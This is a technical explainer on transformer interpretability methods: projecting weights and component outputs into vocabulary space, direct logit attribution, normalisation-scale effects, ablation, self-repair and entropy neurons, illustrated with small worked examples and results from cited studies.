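# Projecting transformer weights and sublayer outputs into vocabulary space

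## How a transformer turns internal vectors into token scores

Vocabulary projection is a technique for interpreting a language model's internal vectors as words. These vectors are long lists of numbers that are hard for people to interpret directly. In its last step, the model multiplies a vector by a matrix to score every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Researchers multiply the same matrix with other vectors from inside the model, such as the output of one attention head, the weights of one neuron, or a gradient. Each multiplication gives a ranked list of words. The technique belongs to interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs, and it needs no extra training or labelled data. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, classes its evidence as correlational, which is weaker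 than evidence from experiments that alter part of the model and measure the effect.

### Tokens and the running sum

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A model's vocabulary is its fixed list of tokens. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model on which researchers first tried many of these methods, has 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. The open-weight models described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) have 201,088.

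A transformer, the standard design for language models, starts by looking up each input token's embedding, a vector stored in the embedding matrix W_E. This vector has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 2,880 in gpt-oss. It is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps at each token position from the first layer to the last. GPT-2 also adds a vector for the token's position to the embedding, whereas most newer models handle position inside the attention heads.

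Each layer then adds to the residual stream twice. Its attention heads go first. A head moves information between positions: it takes the vectors at the current and earlier positions, transforms each with a fixed matrix, and adds them up with weights that say how much each position counts. If x_j is the normalised vector at position j, the head's output at position i is

Σ_j a_ij W_VO x_j

where a_ij is the attention weight and W_VO, the value-output matrix, is the product of two weight matrices that belong to the head. The feed-forward layer comes next and works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector with one matrix, applies a non-linear function to the result, and multiplies with a second matrix to get back to the length of the residual stream. That output, too, is a sum, with one fixed vector per neuron, scaled by how active the neuron is.

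Program code usually joins the heads of a layer together and multiplies them with one large output matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that this is the same as letting every head add its own vector independently. So the vector at the end is a plain sum. Write e for the embedding, h for the output of a head and f for the output of a feed-forward layer. Leaving out bias terms,

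x_final = e + Σ (all heads) h + Σ (all feed-forward layers) f

The larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers with 64 heads each, so its x_final is a sum of 2,341 vectors: one embedding, 2,304 head outputs and 36 feed-forward outputs. Any part of the model that adds its own term, including a single neuron, counts as a component.

Some recent models do not use the plain sum. DeepSeek's V4 models have four residual streams per position, and a small input-dependent matrix mixes them between layers (DeepSeek, 2026). Each component's output is still added, but later mixing spreads it across the streams, so its weight in the final state varies with the input. Kimi K3 uses Attention Residuals (Kimi, 2026), where the input to each layer is a weighted average of the embedding and all earlier layer outputs. The weights depend on the outputs themselves, and *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the formula. Methods that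 rely on the plain sum would need reworking for both designs, but not for GPT-2 or the other models in the early projection experiments.

### From the final vector to probabilities

Before the last multiplication the model rescales x_final. This final normalisation keeps the size of the vector under control, and it comes in two versions. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry with a learned number, and adds a learned offset. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and, in its usual form, the offset. With r(x) for the root mean square of the entries, γ for the vector of learned numbers, and ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry, RMSNorm is

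N(x) = γ ⊙ x / r(x)

The unembedding matrix W_U then turns the normalised vector into scores. It has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the row for token w is the vector u_w. The model multiplies u_w and the normalised vector entry by entry and adds up the results. This dot product is the score of w, called its logit.

logit(w) = u_w · N(x_final)

A dot product is large when two vectors are long and point in similar directions, zero when they are perpendicular, and negative when they point in opposed directions. Last comes the softmax, which turns logits into probabilities that add up to one:

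p(w) = exp(logit(w)) / Σ_k exp(logit(k))

Dividing by r(x) is the only step here that does not treat the components separately, because r depends on their whole sum. But r is a single number, so once it is known for a given input, every logit splits exactly into one amount per component. Direct logit attribution is based on this split. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti et al., 2024) describes the decomposition and a common shortcut, which is to multiply γ into the unembedding matrix beforehand so that (γ ⊙ u_w) replaces u_w.

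Leaving out the normalisation can change a vector's word list. Dividing by r scales all scores equally and keeps their order, but multiplying by γ can change the order. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) left out the normalisation in their study of GPT-2, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, and then checked that their findings held with it.

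### Projecting any vector

Nothing in the last multiplication requires that the vector be x_final. For any vector v as long as the residual stream, the vocabulary projection of v is

W_U v

which is a list of scores, one per token, and the score for token w is u_w · v. The few tokens with the highest scores, or the lowest, form the top-token list.

In a made-up model with three tokens and two dimensions, one component adds the vector a = (1, 0) and another adds b = (0, 0.5), so their sum is v = (1, 0.5).

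| Token | u_w | Score from a | Score from b | Score from v | Probability from v alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 1) | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.72 |
| dog | (2, −1) | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.26 |
| the | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.02 |

The scores from a and b add up to the scores from v. The scores from v alone would not show that a raises both animals' scores equally and b accounts for the difference between them.

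The score for "dog" from v is positive, but v lowers the token's probability to 0.26 from the one third that each token would have with no vector. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so a token gains probability only if its score is higher than a kind of average over the vocabulary. A positive score increases a token's value before the softmax divides by the total, but it does not always increase the probability, although Geva and colleagues write that it does. The ranking of tokens is therefore safer to interpret than the sign of a score.

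Elhage and colleagues point out that the individual entries of the residual stream need not mean anything, which is a reason to use the unembedding vectors rather than read the entries of v directly. One could rotate the whole space and adjust every matrix to match, and the model would behave identically despite containing different numbers. The dot product of v with u_w would stay the same because both vectors would rotate together.

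The idea goes back to the logit lens of 2020, which applies the final normalisation and W_U to the whole residual stream after each layer, as if the model ended there. In GPT-2, this gives a guess at the next token that mostly improves from layer to layer. Component projections apply W_U to one term of the residual stream's sum at a time. They have the same weakness as the logit lens, because an early-layer vector may encode its content in a form that W_U does not pick up. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the logit lens's early-layer readouts as uninterpretable. The paper's remedy, the Jacobian lens, first multiplies the vector by a matrix that approximates the average effect of all later layers.

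### Activations, weight vectors and matrices

How far a top-token list generalises depends on what went into the projection.

The scores from a vector that the model computes on one input, such as a head's output at the last word of a sentence, apply only to that input. The same head may add a very different vector on another sentence.

A fixed weight vector v, such as the output weights of one neuron, gives the same list of token scores for every input. The input determines the number that multiplies those scores. Geva and colleagues call u_w · v the static score and the neuron's activation the dynamic coefficient. A large coefficient magnifies all the scores, one near zero makes them negligible for that input, and a negative one reverses their order.

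If a matrix M maps one residual-stream vector to another, as W_VO does, the product W_U M W_E is a table with a row and a column for every token. Each entry is the amount by which an input token raises or lowers an output token's score through M. For gpt-oss, the table would have about 40 billion entries. The simplest case is W_U W_E, which applies the unembedding directly to an embedding, skipping every layer. Elhage and colleagues found that this path tends to hold statistics about pairs of neighbouring words, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". For this reason they also warn that the unembedding, despite its name, is not the reverse of the embedding.

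### Tied and untied embeddings

Some models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. With these tied embeddings, W_U is the transpose of W_E, so u_w is the embedding of w. GPT-2 ties its embeddings, as do many small recent models; *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2. Larger models more often keep two matrices. Qwen3 models have tied embeddings up to 4 billion parameters and untied ones from 8 billion. The gpt-oss model card gives 1.16 billion parameters for embedding and unembedding together, which matches two separate matrices of 201,088 by 2,880.

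Whether a model is tied or untied affects what a projection can detect. Suppose a component adds the embedding of the input token "cat" to the residual stream. In a tied model, the score for "cat" is the squared length of that embedding, so "cat" tends to appear near the top of the list. A reader can't tell from the list alone whether this is a trace of the input or a push towards the output. In an untied model, the same trace may not show up at all. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.012 between each token's input and output vectors in an untied version of OLMo-1B, an open research model. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. A researcher looking for traces of input tokens in such a model has to compare the vector with W_E instead.

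Lopardo and colleagues also compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B to see whether a tied matrix is more like an input matrix or an output matrix. Because the two models do not share coordinates, they first fitted a linear map between the matrices. The tied matrix then had an average similarity of 0.719 to the untied output matrix and 0.525 to the untied input matrix. The two models were trained on different versions of the data, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled, but GPT-Neo (tied) and Pythia (untied) showed the same pattern, with similarities of 0.637 for the output matrix and 0.507 for the input matrix. This is mildly encouraging for vocabulary projection, because it suggests that a tied matrix is closer to an output matrix than to an even compromise between the two roles.

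### When a list is informative

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) tries to estimate how many such directions would fit.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separately trained network meant to undo this mixing. It rewrites a model's activations as a sum of learned directions, only a few of which are active at once. Each direction is called an SAE feature. If a feature has as many dimensions as the residual stream, projecting it through W_U gives a top-token list, as it does for any other vector of that size. Zhang and colleagues show a feature whose list includes "Food" and "food".

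But W_U gives every vector a list of token scores, so even a vector that has nothing to do with the next token has thirty highest-scoring tokens. In the models that Elhage and colleagues examined, the unembedding vectors lay mostly in a small part of the residual-stream space, so components could use the rest to pass information to later layers with little direct effect on the logits.

People are also good at finding patterns in word lists. Geva and colleagues had graduate students look through the top 30 tokens of neuron output vectors and note any pattern that at least four tokens shared. In GPT-2, 37% of the top tokens fitted a pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors with the same mean and spread. In a second model, the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%. Since a projection is always possible and some of its lists will look meaningful by chance, a meaningful-looking list is not enough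 to establish what a component does.

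## Direct logit attribution: dividing a token's score among components

Direct logit attribution splits a token's score into the amounts that each component added to it. Leave out the final normalisation for now, and write c_1, c_2 and so on for the vectors that add up to the final residual-stream vector. The dot product with a sum equals the sum of the dot products, so

logit(w) = u_w · (c_1 + c_2 + …) = u_w · c_1 + u_w · c_2 + …

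and u_w · c_i is the contribution of component i to token w. The split takes every output as it stands. It ignores that later components may react to an earlier one or even erase its output, as Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found for one head in a four-layer model.

A head's contribution can be divided further in the same way, into one amount per position, u_w · (a_ij W_VO x_j), and a feed-forward layer's into one amount per neuron. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), a study of how models recall facts, separates head contributions by source token, and *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) adds up these per-token contributions over spans of the prompt.

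### Paris and Rome

A made-up model has two dimensions and two tokens, Paris with the vector (2, 1) and Rome with (2, −1). Its final vector is the sum of an embedding e = (1, 0), an attention output a = (0, 2) and a feed-forward output m = (1, −1).

| | e | a | m | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Rome | 2 | −2 | 3 | 3 |
| Paris minus Rome | 0 | 4 | −2 | 2 |

The three vectors add up to (2, 1), whose dot products with the two token vectors are indeed 5 and 3.

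Component m adds three times as much to Rome as to Paris, so it cuts Paris's lead by 2, although someone looking only at the first row would count it as favouring Paris. The embedding adds 2 to both tokens, so it doesn't affect the lead, which comes entirely from a.

The last row has an exact meaning in terms of probability. Dividing p(Paris) by p(Rome) cancels the total in the softmax, which leaves

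log [p(Paris) / p(Rome)] = logit(Paris) − logit(Rome)

So a component that adds d to the difference multiplies the odds by exp(d). Including m lowers the odds for Paris from exp(4), about 55 to 1, to exp(2), about 7 to 1, and lowers the probability of Paris from 0.98 to 0.88.

A component's effect on a probability depends on the order in which the components are added, so probabilities don't split into fixed shares as logits do. Adding a to e before adding m raises the probability of Paris from 0.50 to 0.98, while adding a last raises it from 0.12 to 0.88. Either way, a adds 4 to the logit difference, which is a good reason to split logits instead of probabilities.

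Researchers pick prompts with one right answer and one plausible wrong answer. In a common test sentence, John and Mary go to a store, and the model must predict whom Mary gives a bottle of milk to. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) measures performance on this sentence as the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary". The main positive contributions to this difference come from heads that copy the right name.

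Attribution is simplest in a model with only two outputs, because the difference between their logits determines both probabilities. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) analyses small transformers that distinguish elliptic curves of rank 0 from those of rank 1 (the rank measures roughly how large a curve's set of rational solutions is). Across 50 models, the second feed-forward layer had a mean absolute contribution 3.2 times that of the first and 7.5 times that of an individual attention head. The paper therefore goes on to study the neurons in the second feed-forward layer.

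With a larger vocabulary, m can raise Paris's score relative to one token and lower it relative to another, so a claim about its effect on Paris's relative score must name the comparison token. For example, if a third token, "the", has the vector (−4, 0), its score from m is −4, so m contributes +5 to the difference between Paris and "the", but −2 to the difference between Paris and Rome.

### When a component raises a probability

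Suppose that p(k) is the probability of token k without a certain component, and that the component then adds s_k to each logit. The new probability of token w is

p_new(w) = p(w) exp(s_w) / Σ_k p(k) exp(s_k)

The token gains probability exactly when

s_w > log Σ_k p(k) exp(s_k)

The right-hand side is the logarithm of the probability-weighted average of exp(s). In the two-token example, the probabilities before m are 0.982 for Paris and 0.018 for Rome, so the threshold is log(0.982 × exp(1) + 0.018 × exp(3)), or about 1.11. Paris gets only 1 from m, which is below the threshold, so it loses probability to Rome, which gets 3.

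The threshold is never lower than the probability-weighted average of the scores, and it is close to that average when the scores are small. Because the threshold depends on p, a component with the same scores on two inputs can raise a token's probability on one and lower it on the other. If "the" had been the main alternative to Paris and Rome had had almost no probability, m would have raised the probability of Paris.

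A token can also become more probable without an increase in its own logit, if the logits of other tokens fall. McDougall and colleagues studied a head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the logits of tokens the model is about to repeat. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, earlier layers predict "love" again. By lowering the logit of "love", the head can make "war" more probable even if it adds nothing to the logit of "war".

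### Logit differences and mean-centring

The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so adding the same vector to every u_w doesn't change any probability. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) confirms this numerically, combining such shifts with changes of coordinates. Across 100 rewritten versions of a ten-class output layer and 1,000 random input vectors, no probability changed by more than about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error.

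The raw contributions do change. Adding (−3, 0) to both token vectors turns Paris into (−1, 1) and Rome into (−1, −1). The score from m falls from 1 to −2 for Paris and from 3 to 0 for Rome. Rome is still 2 ahead and the model behaves identically, but the score for Paris has changed sign.

The shift changes all of a component's scores by the same amount, so it preserves each component's ranking of tokens but not the ranking of components for a single token. The contributions of e, a and m to Paris change from 2, 2 and 1 to −1, 2 and −2, so e is no longer tied with a. An arbitrary offset is therefore a bigger problem for attribution than for top-token lists.

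*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) uses the same freedom in an image classifier. The experiment added the same quantity to every class score, ten times the sum of the activations at one corner of the last pooling layer. The classifier's outputs stayed the same, but Grad-CAM, a method that maps which image regions count towards a class, produced a very different map.

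Logit differences solve the problem because the offset cancels. Mean-centring, the other common solution, subtracts the average token vector ū from every u_w, so that each component's scores average zero over the vocabulary. In the two-token example, ū is (2, 0) and the centred contributions to Paris are 0, 2 and −1. Before this argument was applied to transformers, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), on the DeepLIFT attribution method, recommended centring the weights before a softmax so that a unit that adds equally to all classes is given a contribution of zero.

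Another advantage of centred logits is that an outsider can compute them from a model's output. Many commercial models return only log-probabilities, and *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) shows that centring these gives exactly the centred logits, although the offset in the raw logits can't be recovered.

The shared part is large in GPT-2 Small, where *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.518 between the token vectors and their mean. A component that writes along this mean raises the scores of most tokens at once, so its raw contribution to any one of them can look large.

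Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, justify centring by arguing that the contribution then measures how much a component raises the token's probability. This is only approximately true, because centring compares a token with the plain average over the vocabulary, whereas the exact condition weights tokens by their probability. In the example with "the", the vectors (2, 1), (2, −1) and (−4, 0) average to zero, so they are already centred. Paris gets +1 from m, yet m lowers its probability from 0.98 to 0.88. The low score of "the" pulls the average down, although "the" has almost no probability to lose. Most tokens in a real vocabulary also have almost no probability, so the difference between a token's score and that of a serious rival is usually more informative than a centred score.

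A component's contribution to a single raw logit does not show whether the component favours that token over others. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines prompts that forbid a model to use a certain word. It reports that, in the late layers, feed-forward contributions to the forbidden word's logit were +12.4 when the model used the word and +9.7 when it obeyed, while attention contributed −0.8 and −1.2. It concludes that feed-forward layers push towards the word. But the feed-forward contributions would also be positive if those layers raised every token's logit. Comparing them with the contributions to an acceptable alternative would show whether the layers favour the forbidden word over that alternative.

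### Freezing the normalisation scale

The final normalisation breaks the exact split, because its divisor r depends on the whole sum. The usual solution is to record the value r* that the model used on the input and treat it as a constant. With RMSNorm, the contribution of a component c to token w becomes

(γ ⊙ u_w) · c / r*

and the contributions again add up exactly to the logit. With LayerNorm, one also subtracts each component's own average, a linear step that one can merge into the neighbouring weights, as Elhage and colleagues point out.

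In the Paris and Rome example, let every entry of γ be 1. The final vector (2, 1) has r* = √2.5, about 1.58, so we divide every number in the table by r*. The contributions to the difference become 0, 2.530 and −1.265, which add up to 1.265.

This accounts exactly for the logits on that input, but it does not predict what would happen without a component. Without e, the final vector would be (1, 1), with a root mean square of 1, and Paris would lead by 2 instead of 1.265. So e affects the lead even though it contributes zero to it, because it makes the vector longer, which shrinks the other components' contributions after normalization. For the logit of Paris alone, e contributes 1.265, but removing it and recalculating the scale lowers the logit by only 0.162.

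Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this gap for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. On 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, they compared each head's frozen-scale contribution to the correct token's logit with the change in that logit after they subtracted the head's output and recalculated the normalisation. The average error was 49% of the average size of the recalculated effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. They then fine-tuned the model to work with a fixed divisor in place of each LayerNorm's variable one. The model lost little accuracy, and the error fell to zero.

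The 49% error is large, but it was measured on single logits and may be smaller for logit differences. A change of scale multiplies the whole logit, including any offset that all tokens share, and that offset cancels when one logit is subtracted from another.

Some components affect predictions mainly through the LayerNorm scale. Baroni and colleagues studied three "confidence neurons" in the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Medium. These neurons have large output weights and affect all logits almost equally, so centred attribution assigns them scores near zero. Yet replacing their activations with averages made the original model's predictions worse, while it had no effect in the version without LayerNorm.

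*Summing Up the Facts* instead writes a head's contribution as LayerNorm applied to that head's output and then multiplied by W_U, as do Bhargav and Gu (2024) in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*. Taken literally, this gives each component its own scale. With RMSNorm, e, a and m would then contribute 2.83, 1.41 and 1.00 to Paris, a total of 5.24, but the actual logit is 3.16. A component's score would also stay the same if its output were ten times as long, so the scores would not show which component matters most.

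Leaving out the scale does less harm. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) notes that the scale varies from one generated token to the next, so leaving it out distorts comparisons between steps but keeps the ranking of heads within a step. Leaving out γ, however, can change that ranking.

### Gain and biases

One can merge γ into the token vectors before or after centring with the same result. Chen and colleagues put the gain, the centring and the frozen scale into one formula, which in the notation used here is

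[γ ⊙ (u_w − ū)] · c / r*

where r* is now the standard deviation that LayerNorm divides by. For the contributions to add up, LayerNorm's subtraction of the average has to be merged into the weights first.

GPT-2 has biases throughout, but many recent models have few or none. The output bias of an attention or feed-forward layer adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, so it gets a contribution like any other term. A head's attention weights sum to one, so its value bias adds the same vector wherever the head attends. This vector is best added to the layer's output bias, so that the head's contribution includes only what the head moved from other positions.

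The offset β in the final LayerNorm adds u_w · β to the logit of w on every input. This term belongs to no component, so a complete split has to list it separately. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* reports that in GPT-2 Small the term is strongly negative for many rare tokens, so it favors common tokens by default.

Raw contributions also depend on software settings. TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, previously merged the gain and centred the unembedding by default. Version 3, released in April 2026, introduced a loader that keeps the original weights unless the user requests these changes, and version 4 removed the old loader in September. Two studies that use the library on the same model can therefore report different raw contributions. Their contributions to a logit difference should still agree if both studies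 apply the full normalisation.

### Attribution compared with top-token lists

Attribution and top-token lists use the same table of scores, with a row for each token and a column for each component. Attribution takes the row of a chosen token, or the difference between two rows, and compares the components' scores. A top-token list takes the column of one component and sorts the tokens by score.

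The results can be quite different. Rome is at the top of the list for m, but it would still be there if m were a thousand times smaller and had no noticeable effect on the output. A component may also contribute more to the chosen token than any other component does but raise hundreds of other tokens further, so the chosen token does not appear in its top-token list.

Whole columns are useful when researchers don't know in advance which token to examine. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained a transformer on Sudoku, with one token for each digit in each cell. They projected the outputs of heads that attend to a particular row, column or box, and found that these heads lower the scores of digits already present there and raise the scores of missing digits. Looking only at a head's contribution to the score of one correct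 move would not have revealed this rule. They also call this direct logit attribution, so readers can't tell from the name alone which calculation a paper used.

Attribution on narrow tasks gave a misleading picture of the GPT-2 head that McDougall and colleagues studied. On sentences like the one about John and Mary, the head consistently pushes the model towards the wrong name. McDougall and colleagues looked at the tokens whose logits it lowers most across ordinary web text and found that it mainly suppresses repetition, which improves the model's predictions overall.

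## Direct effect and total effect

Direct logit attribution measures only a component's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the logits if no later component reacts to it and the normalisation scale stays fixed. The total effect includes those reactions. To measure it, researchers replace the component's output, run the rest of the model again and compare the logits.

Write c for the component's output on some input and c′ for the replacement. With RMSNorm, and r* for the scale in the normal run,

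direct effect on w = (γ ⊙ u_w) · (c − c′) / r*

total effect on w = logit(w) with c − logit(w) with c′

Replacing an output in this way is called ablation. In zero ablation, c′ is the zero vector; in mean ablation, it is the component's average output; and in resample ablation, it is the component's output on an unrelated text. With zero ablation, the direct effect equals the contribution from attribution.

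### How the two effects come apart

In the Paris and Rome example, the final vector (2, 1) is the sum of e = (1, 0), a = (0, 2) and m = (1, −1), and Paris leads by 1.265 after RMSNorm. Removing one vector and leaving the other two as they were gives these results:

| Removed | Final vector | Scale | Paris's lead | Total effect on the lead | Direct effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (2, 1) | 1.581 | 1.265 | | |
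| e | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | −0.735 | 0 |
| a | (2, −1) | 1.581 | −1.265 | 2.530 | 2.530 |
| m | (1, 2) | 1.581 | 2.530 | −1.265 | −1.265 |

The two effects agree for a and m only because removing either one happens to leave the length of the final vector unchanged. Removing e shortens the vector, which changes the lead through the scale alone. The direct effects add up to the lead of 1.265, but the total effects add up to 0.530, which doesn't match any quantity in the model, so they can't serve as shares of a logit.

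A component's output can also depend on the outputs of earlier components. Suppose m comes from a feed-forward layer that subtracts half of whatever a added to the second entry. With a = (0, 2), m is still (1, −1), so the normal run is unchanged. But removing a now changes m to (1, 0) and the final vector to (2, 0), so Paris and Rome tie. The total effect of a on the lead is therefore 1.265, half of its direct effect. Attribution still gives 2.530 for a and −1.265 for m, which doesn't show that m depends on a.

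### Erasure in GELU-4L

Elhage and colleagues suspected that real models contain components like this m. A transformer has many more neurons and head dimensions than residual-stream dimensions, so some components might clear out old information to make room for new. Janiak and colleagues looked for such erasure in GELU-4L, a small research model with four layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. They measured how much of a head's output b was still present in a later residual-stream vector x with the projection ratio

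(x · b) / (b · b)

The ratio is 1 if x contains b in full, 0 if nothing of b is left, and negative if x points against b.

On 300 samples of the model's training text, one head in the first layer, L0H2 (layer 0, head 2, counting from zero), stood out. The ratio for its output was about 1 through the first two layers, then dropped to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote output that opposed L0H2's. Together they removed a median of 90.7% of it, and the middle half of cases ranged from 70% to 113%, so they sometimes overshot.

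Janiak and colleagues tested whether the six heads were writing in the opposite direction because of L0H2's output or for unrelated reasons. They subtracted that output from the vectors that the layer 2 heads copy from, and left everything else alone. The ratio after layer 2 then stayed at 0.91, so the erasing heads do respond to what L0H2 wrote.

Attribution counts L0H2 and the erasing heads as separate contributors with opposite signs. Janiak and colleagues computed both sets of contributions to the logit difference between the model's top two next tokens at every position of 30 text samples. For the erasing heads, they used only the part of the output that depended on L0H2. The two sets had a correlation of −0.702, and the fitted line had a slope of −0.613, so on average the later heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution. This is lower than the projection ratio of 90.7%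 because it measures the effect on particular pairs of tokens, whereas the projection ratio is calculated from the whole vector.

They then built four prompts to show how this could mislead someone. They picked tokens whose unembedding vectors were aligned with L0H2's output and wrote a text that made each token the natural next word:

- "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", where the model predicts "bottom" ahead of "top"
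- "I went to university at Michigan", where it predicts "State" ahead of "University"
- the start of a Python class, where it predicts the double underscore that opens many method names
- "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist", where it predicts "Church" ahead of "church"

Attribution assigned L0H2 a substantial share of the winning margin each time, but the head's contribution stayed about the same when Janiak and colleagues fed it unrelated text of the same length. Its output favours "bottom" over "top" whether or not the text mentions a cupboard, so its share of the margin does not show that it helped to work out the answer. As one would expect, unrelated input greatly changed the contributions of the four other heads that contributed most on these prompts.

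The swap shows only that L0H2's contribution is constant, which would also be true of a bias term that no later head erases. The evidence for erasure is the projection ratio and the negative correlation, and it comes from one head in one small model, on prompts chosen to make attribution fail. Constant contributions and erasure are both easy to check for. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers, which cancels constant contributions, and adding an ablation to every attribution.

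### Self-repair

Erasure also affects ablation. If later heads cancel 70% of what an earlier head adds to a logit, removing the earlier head also removes the cancellation, and the logit falls by only 30% of the head's direct effect. Someone who saw only the ablation result might think the model had compensated for the damage.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how often the loss of a head does less damage than its direct effect suggests. They ablated attention heads one at a time, mostly by resampling, and recorded the change in the logit of the correct next token (Δlogit) and the change in the head's direct effect (ΔDE). They define

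self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

If an ablation takes away a direct effect of 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

On a million tokens of training text for Pythia-1B, an open research model, removing a head often lowered the correct logit by less than the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda found the same in other model sizes and families, mostly for heads in later layers. The repair was usually incomplete, and it varied a lot even for a single head. It could be negligible on one token and exceed the head's direct effect on another, so that the model did better without the head. One head in Pythia-410M had a significant direct effect, but that effect had no clear correlation with the effect of removing the head.

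Part of the repair involves no later component at all. Let S be the normalisation scale before the ablation and S′ the scale after it. If nothing downstream reacts, then

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

The same formula works for a logit difference. For e in the Paris and Rome example, S is 1.581, S′ is 1 and ΔDE is 0, so the logit difference changes by 0.581 × 1.265, which is the 0.735 in the table.

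Self-repair comes from the first term. When an ablation shortens the final vector, S/S′ is above 1 and the other components' contributions grow. Rushing and Nanda checked this for a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. The scale fell on 91% of those tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation. They argue that when a head strongly predicts the right token, its output usually points the same way as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it shortens the vector.

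On average across many layers, the change of scale compensated for around 30% of a head's direct effect. Individual values had to be capped between 0 and 100% to get a usable average, so the figure is a rough indication. Zero ablation gave the oddest results. Zero-ablating another head, in the last layer of Pythia-160M, sometimes raised the logit of the correct token even though the head's direct effect on that token was positive. Pythia's attention and feed-forward layers run in parallel, so no component comes after the last layer's heads, and only the change of scale could have caused the increase.

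Feed-forward neurons account for some of the remaining repair. Rushing and Nanda found neurons that lowered the correct token's logit in the normal run and lowered it less after the ablation, as in the 70% example. A few neurons often accounted for a large part of the repair. In Llama-7B, whose feed-forward layers have 11,008 neurons each, the top repairing neuron restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The repairing neurons varied from token to token. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Attention heads can repair in the same way, as the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 Small does.

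It is odd that models repair damage that never occurs in training. Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that many components work by improving a running prediction of the next token. If one head fails to move a name into place, a later head that can also move names does so instead. This idea fits the finding that some heads in GPT-2 Small that seemed to be only backups for copying names also copy names on other text. However, heads that continue repeated passages don't seem to have such substitutes, which doesn't fit the idea.

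### Ablation as a check on attribution

Self-repair makes ablation a less reliable check on attribution. Researchers often use it this way, assuming that removing a component shows what it does. But if removing a head with a large direct effect changes nothing, the head may not matter, or it may matter and something else takes over when it is gone.

Ablation can also put the model into a state that no real input would produce. Some of the apparent compensation is then a by-product of the intervention, as the change of scale seems to be. Rushing and Nanda advise against zero ablation because it changes the length of the residual stream most. They also suggest holding the normalisation scale fixed, or replacing a component's output only along chosen paths through the model.

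Ablation is still useful for finding the parts of a model that matter for a task. A few components usually have much larger effects than the rest, and a head among them will normally remain there even if self-repair halves its measured effect. Ablation is more likely to miss components whose effects are near the cut-off, and those involved in narrow tasks where the repair may be complete.

It seems best to treat the direct effect and the ablation result as measurements of different things. The direct effect is what a head added to the output on this input, given everything else the model did. An ablation estimates how the model would behave without the head. If the two differ, recomputing the direct effects of all later components after the ablation shows where the difference came from.

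### Entropy neurons

The opposite case is a component with almost no direct effect and a large total effect. Suppose that a neuron adds a vector n for which W_U n is close to zero. Every token's score from n is then near zero, so attribution gives the neuron nothing and its top-token list is close to noise. But n still makes the residual stream longer. If W_U already includes the gain γ, and the normalisation has no offset,

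new logits = old logits × r(x) / r(x + n)

This multiplies all the logits by the same factor. If n is perpendicular to x, the factor is below 1, so the gaps between logits shrink and the token probabilities become more even, but the order of the tokens stays the same.

For example, if the Paris and Rome vectors each have a third entry of 0, and the final vector is (2, 1, 0), its scale is 1.291 and Paris has a probability of 0.82. Adding n = (0, 0, 5) raises the scale to 3.162. Paris's lead over Rome falls from 1.549 to 0.632, and its probability falls from 0.82 to 0.65, although n contributes zero to both tokens.

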